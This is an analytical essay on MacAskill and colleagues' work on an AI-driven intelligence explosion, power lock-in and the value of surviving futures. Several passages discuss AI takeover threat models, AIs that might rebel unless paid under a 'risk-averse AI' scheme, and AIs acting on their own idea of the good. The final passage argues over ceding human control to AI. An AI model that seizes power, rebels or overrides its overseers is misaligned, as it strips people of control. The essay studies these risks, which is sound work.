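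AI might also speed up its own development through a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI algorithms and the better AI improves them further, without needing more hardware. Such a loop can slow down and stop. The first successful office photocopier helped engineers design its successor, but progress in photocopiers never became explosive. For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance, over many doublings. Studies of several kinds of software suggest that this generally happens, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a self-sustaining loop at roughly even.

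Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the feedback loop. The table shows how much they expect each input to grow in the decade after parity. The conservative scenario has no feedback loop and no larger training runs.

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No growth | 1,000-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10,000-fold | 10⁷-fold |
| Inference compute | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
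| AI research effort | 10⁷-fold | 10¹⁴-fold |

### How much research a century of progress takes

More researchers don't produce proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = α S^λ A^(−β).

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number speeds up progress by only about 68%. They set β at 2.4 because people find the easy ideas first. Once technology is twice as advanced, the same number of researchers make it grow less than a fifth as fast.

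Technology grows at a steady rate when the rise in research effort, S, exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. That rate is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and 4% more researchers a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. A "century" of progress means a hundred years at this rate.

To fit a century of technological progress into a decade, technology has to grow ten times as fast as usual, at 12.5% a year. Reaching that rate immediately requires research effort to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Sustaining it requires research effort to grow ten times as fast as usual, at 40% a year, which multiplies effort by a further 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold. If research effort rises gradually instead, the total has to be somewhat larger, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put it at about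 one doubling a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over the decade.

Even their conservative scenario provides a ten million-fold increase. They calculate that technology would reach about 50 times its starting level, which would otherwise take more than 300 years.

### Experiments and equipment

The equation treats research as pure thought, but drug trials take years and particle physicists need colliders. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore try a version in which research effort equals C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. If P doesn't grow at all, thinking has to jump about 80-fold at the start instead of 21.5-fold, then grow by 57% a year instead of 40%. The total increase in thinking over the decade is then about 7,400-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, which is a thousandth of the increase in the conservative scenario.

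This version is favourable to their case because it implies that ten times as much thinking always yields five times as much research from the same laboratories, however much thinking has already gone into using them well. Phil Trammell suggested a less favourable model, in which extra researchers first take on the tasks that many people can do at once, and eventually have little to do but wait for experiments. Progress then depends on the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, only a little above the 15% that would count as ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this model "the case no longer seems clear", especially as the model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

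The concession matters more than they suggest, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If research effort rises fivefold each year, growth averages about 10.6%, and the decade contains about 70 years of progress. Restoring the earlier assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find would cut that roughly in half. Several decades of progress in one would still strain every institution, but a full century looks much less certain than the simple model's margins imply.

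The economists Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, doubt that AI will greatly increase the output of ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that these critics mostly model AI that can't replace a human researcher, and that their calculations contain an error. The first answer is fair, since MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument only concerns what happens after AI matches human researchers. But anyone who doubts that AI will match them can accept the whole growth model and still expect ordinary progress.

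MacAskill and Moorhouse also think AI would find ways around the bottlenecks. AI researchers could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiment. Average progress could also be fast despite some slow fields if mathematics, computer science and computational biology advance quickly enough. But they caution in a footnote that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when its productivity rises sharply, as happened with farming. A century's worth of progress that consisted mostly of theorems and software would also produce fewer new weapons and medicines than the years from 1925 to 2025 did.

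So far, mathematics fits their prediction that fields that need few experiments would speed up first. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* But proofs don't require laboratory work, so this result is little evidence of how quickly AI can advance fields that do.

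Robots might eventually remove the shortage of equipment too. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a $100,000 robot working around the clock could do the work of five people on $50,000 a year, so it would pay for itself within six months. Once robots can build factories and more robots, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect industrial output to double every few years or even every few months. But people would have to build the first robots, so this "industrial explosion" would start slowly and might come too late to help much in the first years after parity.

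### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a grand challenge if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The scale runs from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation whose members are all perfectly moral and work together. The term covers more than existential risks. For example, a regime that permanently seized 1% of all resources would qualify, even though it would leave most of humanity's potential intact. People who care only about the next few decades can instead ask how much a development changes the value of those decades.

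MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of challenges includes takeover by misaligned AI, concentration of power, value lock-in and new weapons. They calculate that a large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly, beetle-sized drone for every person on Earth. Governments would have to decide who may claim resources in space, and whether AI systems that might be conscious should have rights. Giving each AI a vote, for example, would hand power to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest. Competition could reward the countries that took the most risks with safety, and persuasive AI could damage people's ability to reason together. The list also includes opportunities that people might waste, such as enough wealth for everyone to live well, and developments that nobody has thought of yet.

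Solving one of these problems can make another worse. A single AGI project would have less reason to cut corners on safety than several rivals, but it would put more power in fewer hands. Rights for AI systems might give them less reason to rebel, but could also rule out some methods of aligning them.

### Why not leave the rest to superintelligence?

Many people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only problem worth working on in advance. If alignment fails, they argue, AI takes over and the other preparations are wasted. If it succeeds, superintelligence can solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning in some cases. They see little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better, and limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now.

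But some challenges will arrive before superintelligence can help. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power because the same group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than AI takeover, because AI systems can take over more easily if they have human allies who already hold some power.

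Other opportunities will disappear. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last major space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years with almost no changes. Presidents and chief executives usually serve for years, so whoever is in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when it ends.

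Power-sharing deals are easiest to make before anyone knows who will win. Suppose a government thinks it has a 20% chance of controlling everything after the race to superintelligence, and that it values resources by the square root of its share. A guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth only 0.2, so the government should accept the guaranteed share. After winning, it would lose by sharing. The argument doesn't work for a government that values every extra bit of power equally, because the two options are worth the same to it. The loser also has to trust the winner to keep the deal when nothing can force the winner to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very difficult, though they hope AI can help. The case of an early power grab is more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise.

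Even an aligned superintelligence can only help people who listen to it. In the interview *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, recorded in February 2025, MacAskill said he worries more that people won't care about doing the right thing than that they won't know what it is. He compared this to factory farming, where anyone can easily find out how the animals suffer, but many people choose not to.

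### What to do now

MacAskill and Moorhouse would like to slow down the fastest part of an intelligence explosion. A country or alliance with a large lead could pause without being overtaken. Mandatory safety tests would also slow progress, but they would probably need international agreement. Their most surprising suggestion is to start the explosion earlier. If researchers found more algorithmic improvements now, fewer would be left for AI to make all at once. That might well lower the peak speed of progress, but it would also leave less time to solve alignment before very capable AI arrives.

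They also want developers to build AI tools that improve decisions, such as fact-checkers, forecasters and policy advisers, and want governments to let officials who handle sensitive information use the best models. For space, they suggest requiring broad international consent before anyone sends missions beyond the Solar System. Rules on claiming resources within the Solar System could take effect only once the space economy reached, say, 1% of the size of the Earth's. For digital minds, they mostly call for research, but suggest that a conscious AI should at least be able to refuse tasks for good reasons and say it wants to leave its situation.

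*Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, a list MacAskill and Moorhouse published in March 2026, turns some of this into proposals for new organisations. The first is an independent body that would test AI systems for traits such as honesty and hold developers to their own published rules. Another project would automate research on large strategic questions like those in their 2025 paper.

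In January 2026 MacAskill also proposed a global convention. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once a panel of experts judged that the intelligence explosion was beginning. Countries that also paused could help draft treaties on space, new weapons and the rights of AI systems. A month is very short for this, and the 2025 paper itself says that treaties can take years to negotiate. MacAskill answers that countries would do much of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with national constitutions.

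### AI character

In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that companies should think carefully about how AI systems behave when their instructions conflict or don't cover a situation. They imagine a general who plans a coup and tells an AI to make the new regiment it manages loyal only to him. An AI that follows lawful-looking orders might comply, while another would refuse and report him. The main objection is that companies' choices about AI behavior won't last, because customers will buy the most obedient AI and users will find ways around its refusals. MacAskill and Davidson reply that there may be only a handful of leading companies, with some freedom to choose, and that markets put little pressure on how an AI behaves in something as rare as a constitutional crisis. This reply is good for emergencies like that but weaker for everyday requests, where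 a company can lose customers if its AI is slightly more annoying than its rivals'.

Davidson and MacAskill (2026) also want AI to do some good without being asked. In *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, they compare this to a lorry driver who stops to help at a car crash even though it will delay his journey. But an AI that acts on its own idea of the good might be more likely to seize power. Because of this risk, they prefer to give AI virtues that apply in particular situations rather than goals it would pursue everywhere.

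### Risk-averse AIs

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and MacAskill, proposes a defence in case alignment fails. Developers would train AI systems to prefer a modest, likely payment to a gamble on enormous wealth, and then pay them to cooperate. In the paper's example, an AI values wealth of *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which never exceeds 1, so a rebellion with a 50% chance of success is worth at most 0.5 to it. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay, an offer of $394, or about ten cents a day, is enough to make it cooperate. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand 98% of everything it could gain by rebelling.

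No payment would deter an AI that thought it was more likely to win than to get paid, so Thornley and MacAskill mainly hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could then help align their successors. In a forum discussion of *Risk averse AIs*, one commenter doubted that anything like current training methods could produce risk aversion that lasted in a superintelligence. A co-author replied that he was unsure too, but thought the chance of success was high enough to justify trying, and somewhat higher for AI short of superintelligence.

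### An international AGI project

MacAskill tentatively favours a group of democracies building AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models this project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Releasing a model or changing its basic values would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine countries he suggests. Each founder would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to take full control.

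In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want countries to agree to halt dangerous advances until they can develop AI safely. From that point of view, MacAskill's project would share control of superintelligence but also speed up its development, since he wants it to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and says he would gladly accept that if it put developers far enough ahead to stop when they needed to. But the project would have to choose to stop, and its largest member, with a majority of the votes, might not want to.

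## Could power and values be locked in, and how good would a surviving future be?

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, and many have fallen when those people stopped obeying. Advanced AI and robots could remove this weakness by doing the same jobs without ever refusing. MacAskill's *How to make the future better* (2025) cites an analysis of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who warn that someone could build AI systems loyal to a single person. MacAskill wants to prevent democracies from turning autocratic, and existing autocracies from entrenching themselves or dominating the world.

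Very fast growth could turn a small lead into dominance. In an economy that grows 3% a year, a country six months behind its rival is only about 1.5% poorer. If output doubled every two months, the same delay would leave the leader with eight times as much, and the gap would widen if the doubling time kept shrinking. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar describe how the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government this way. It might automate nearly the whole economy, quickly raise an army and disarm other powers without bloodshed. A private company is less likely to get that far, because its government can monitor it and seize control. If they acted early enough, other countries could also threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips.

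This possibility is one reason MacAskill favours a coalition of democracies over a single country. He and Hadshar would fix each member's share of the votes, since a country could otherwise gain votes by mass-producing digital citizens. They argue that going from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people adds far more moral diversity than expanding that coalition to all eight billion. But the coalition would leave out whole countries and traditions rather than a random sample of people.

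### How an order could last

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant power could try to keep its constitution forever. The power would train an AGI to enforce the constitution and give it authority over military and police AIs. It would store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could inspect the other's AI systems well enough to trust them.

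Future rulers might also live indefinitely or train AIs to imitate them. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. People could choose the values of the next generation, most of whom would probably be AIs. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on subjects who had been designed to sincerely approve of the regime.

Settling space could make a division of power permanent even without a world government. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first can keep them. Auctioning them would favour the richest groups at the time, while a race to claim them would favour the most powerful. MacAskill thinks this could happen soon after an intelligence explosion, because a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to every other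 galaxy within reach.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can probably hold power for ten years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible. For example, if the United States won the race to superintelligence and AGI and then enforced its liberal ideas, the people who wrote its constitution would have shaped the very long-term future.

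The argument works only if each stage is safer than the last. A regime with a 90% chance of surviving each stage has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years. If its risk of falling started at 10% and halved at every stage, it would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

Many people doubt that anything short of extinction can have such lasting effects, because regimes and values have always drifted. MacAskill replies that they could still settle, as a roulette ball does after moving unpredictably. Rulers have lost control because they died, made mistakes, or faced rebellions, foreign rivals and new inventions. Advanced technology could remove each of these causes. He also expects people to try to lock in their values, since rulers have often used violence to make their ideas permanent. In the thirteenth century, for example, a crusade against the Cathars,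 a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people.

This is a good reply to the claim that history rules out lock-in. It does less to show that anyone can predict which early choices will lead to better values, and MacAskill accepts that an effect must be predictable as well as lasting. He is most convincing about dictatorship. People who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments.

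MacAskill now prefers to talk about persistent path-dependence, which covers early events that change the odds for a very long time without fixing a single outcome. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by Forethought, he and Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction. In the LessWrong post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, he also put the chance that an intelligence explosion would begin within ten years at over one in three. These estimates are personal judgements, not derived from a model.

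### Surviving and Flourishing

If people can shape the future in lasting ways, it matters how good the future would be if they merely avoided disaster. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying two quantities, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided, as a share of the best feasible future.

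MacAskill illustrates his view with Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, which gives the future an expected value of 8%. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising Flourishing to 100% instead would bring it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect Flourishing | Ratio |
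|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

The ratio compares the sizes of the two problems, which nobody can solve completely. On the first row's numbers, raising Flourishing by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising Surviving by one point. Work on survival is still the better choice if gaining a point there is more than eight times easier. MacAskill thinks Flourishing is more neglected, because nearly everyone already has reasons to avoid an imminent catastrophe, but that it is probably less tractable. He therefore claims only that the two deserve comparable priority.

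### Why eutopia may be a narrow target

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a eutopia as a future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, meaning the one humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. They measure value by comparing futures with gambles, so a future is worth less than half as much as the best feasible one if a 50-50 gamble between that best future and extinction would be better.

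MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war, on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it. They think one moral mistake could deprive such a world of most of its potential value, even though most people would call it close to ideal. Its citizens might own digital minds that deserve better lives. Or they might give digital minds the vote and let them outnumber humans, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. A world of blissful machines, wonderful if only experience matters, would be nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge are also essential. They point out that today's factory farms may already cancel out most or all of the historical gains in human wellbeing.

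They model this by multiplying several factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. The top one in a thousand futures have a product of at least 0.48, so the average future is about 6.5% as good as one at that threshold.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. They may not be, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also share out space fairly. If the factors always rose and fell together, the average product would be about 0.17, more than five times the average under independence. If each factor ranged only from 0.8 to 1, the average would be about 0.59 even if they were independent. The model illustrates how severe flaws could multiply but gives no evidence that they will be severe.

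MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that most plausible theories of value are "fussy", meaning that few futures come close to the best one unless people deliberately aim for it. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect future confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because people could affect about 20 billion galaxies.

Even if value has an upper limit across the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, so value would still rise almost in proportion to the good humanity adds. The limit could instead apply only to what humanity adds, with good and bad things counted separately. Suppose that one star system of utopia reaches half the limit on good, and one star system of misery reaches half the limit on bad. A civilisation that filled 10²² star systems and got one of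 them terribly wrong would then lose half of the achievable value.

The main exception is a theory that subtracts the bad from the good and then caps the result at a low level. Many futures do well under it. But it also strangely implies that if a million galaxies of suffering were exactly balanced by good things elsewhere, the future would be no better than extinction, yet adding a utopia around one star would make it mostly great.

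### Convergence, trade and threats

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers routinely build aeroplanes. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people, given superintelligent advice, would find the right moral view and act on it. If there are objective moral truths, people might find them alien and ignore them, or avoid learning them. If there aren't, people who start from different values have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two utilitarians would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best and which minds produce them most efficiently.

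Extreme wealth might make people more generous, since they would run out of things they want to buy. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth and give away only about $50 billion. Some people might also want ever more galaxies for themselves.

They put more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. People might also create things that satisfy two moral views at once, such as lives that are both blissful and wise. Trade works less well between groups that want every galaxy for different purposes. It also works less well if a few people hold all the power, because the best moral view may have no supporters among them.

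Threats could spoil these bargains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to torture animals unless Bob pays her. Bob loses whether or not he gives in. If suffering counts for much more than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could outweigh most of the good in the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to prevent such threats even if that requires considerable sacrifices, but they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that could do this.

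A related problem is that people may fail to pay for things they all want. Suppose a million people would each give one cent to have a dollar spent on a good cause. No one will spend the dollar alone, although together they value the result at $10,000. If they agreed that everyone must contribute, they would all be better off by their own standards. A good is called a moral public good if people value it for moral reasons and it benefits all of them in this way. Forethought lists a February 2026 paper by MacAskill, Davidson and Mia Taylor titled *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*. This problem weakens the evidence from billionaires, because people may give far less separately than they would agree to give together.

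In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of its potential. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. An estimate of 5% would raise the ratio from 36 to 76.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if people's values never converge, trying to seize power and impose one's own would achieve little, because one person's share of power is so tiny that even a hundredfold increase would make little difference. If values do converge widely, the future is worth much more, and ordinary work to improve it has larger effects. They therefore think people should act mainly on the assumption of broad convergence. Their argument depends on giving broad convergence a reasonable probability, which their own doubts about it make harder to justify.

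### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many possible futures would still be open, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. He doesn't describe an ideal society, because he thinks people today have almost no idea what one would look like.

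In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that a short period of reflection could lead to a longer one, much as a ruler whose power is secure for ten years might extend that to 20. The proposal gives people with different values a shared goal. But viatopia would need some lasting rules, such as protection for minorities and a ban on seizing power, so its founders would still have to decide what to lock in.

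### Beyond existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Maxipok rule tells altruists to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi test it with a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but make every surviving future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the government because it removes the extinction risk, even though it would lower expected value from 99% to 95% of what certain survival without the 5% loss would be worth.

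The rule would make sense if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to ideal. MacAskill and Assadi reply that different groups may divide up space. If a group with 30% of the galaxies used them perfectly and everyone else wasted theirs, the future would have about 30% of its potential value. Slightly changing each group's share would then matter, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

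MacAskill and Assadi also consider whether the best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than typical ones. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's perceptions of light and sound grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which doesn't contradict the 2025 essays, because Flourishing would be only 5% if typical uses were a twentieth as good as the best.

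Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) changes what the best future might contain. MacAskill, who developed the idea with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, objects that standard theories of population ethics recommend filling the universe with copies of whichever life produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources. He proposes that similar experiences add less and less value as their number grows. If, to exaggerate, *n* copies of an experience were worth *n*/(*n* + 1), a hundred copies would be worth 0.99, while a hundred very different experiences would be worth 50 in total.

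This also blocks the repugnant conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any utopia. MacAskill stipulates that barely good experiences can fill only a small part of the range of possible experiences, so their total value stays below what better experiences can reach. He admits choosing some of this structure because it gives the results he wants. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that, if other people had already saturated certain kinds of bliss and torment, it could be right to send infinitely many people from that bliss to that torment so that one person could eat an M&M. MacAskill concedes that the view has hard-to-accept implications in very bad worlds, but he thinks any theory that avoids fanaticism will have similar ones.

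### How firm is the case for Flourishing?

The ratio of 36 depends on measuring futures as fractions of the best one, and many people would reject MacAskill's fractions. Someone who considers the common-sense utopia nearly ideal, and expects something like it, might put Flourishing at 90%. With Surviving still at 80%, raising Surviving to 100% would then gain 18 percentage points, while raising Flourishing to 100% would gain only 8. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value may sound barren when it would be wonderful.

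MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much the result depends on the scale used to compare theories of value. They compare a safe option, which would probably lead to a common-sense utopia, with a risky one that offers a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They divide their credence equally among three theories of value. If the gap between extinction and the best future counts equally on all three, the risky option is far worse than extinction. If they instead match pairs of theories at points where the theories seem to agree, the risky option is much better than the safe one. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the methods they find most plausible give extra weight to theories that set no upper limit on value, which are fussy. That supports taking Flourishing seriously, but it doesn't support any particular ratio.

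MacAskill acknowledges that preventing extinction may also be easier. People who work on pandemics know what success looks like, while people who design institutions for the far future may disagree about which values to protect. He answers that even preventing extinction involves comparing civilisations. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably evolve to build a civilisation, and aliens might eventually settle this part of the universe anyway. Preventing AI takeover also requires judging that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. This is a fair reply to people who say that nobody can compare future civilisations, but it doesn't make Flourishing easier to improve. One reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* doubts that people know how to reduce existential risk either, since they can't agree whether to slow AI down.

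MacAskill counts permanent human disempowerment as a failure to survive, and his argument for viatopia also counts against any early, irreversible transfer of power. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* was surprised that he nevertheless wants to pause AI only after it reaches human level. Some critics may still fear that this outlook justifies handing the future to AI. If only the value of the future matters, humans have no special claim to run it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI systems with the right values could create a near-best future. MacAskill's reasons for caution also depend on uncertainty about what AI would do with power. If people became confident that AI would govern better, they would have no reason to stay in charge under the arithmetic of Surviving and Flourishing, so anyone who thinks they should would have to defend human control as valuable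 in itself.
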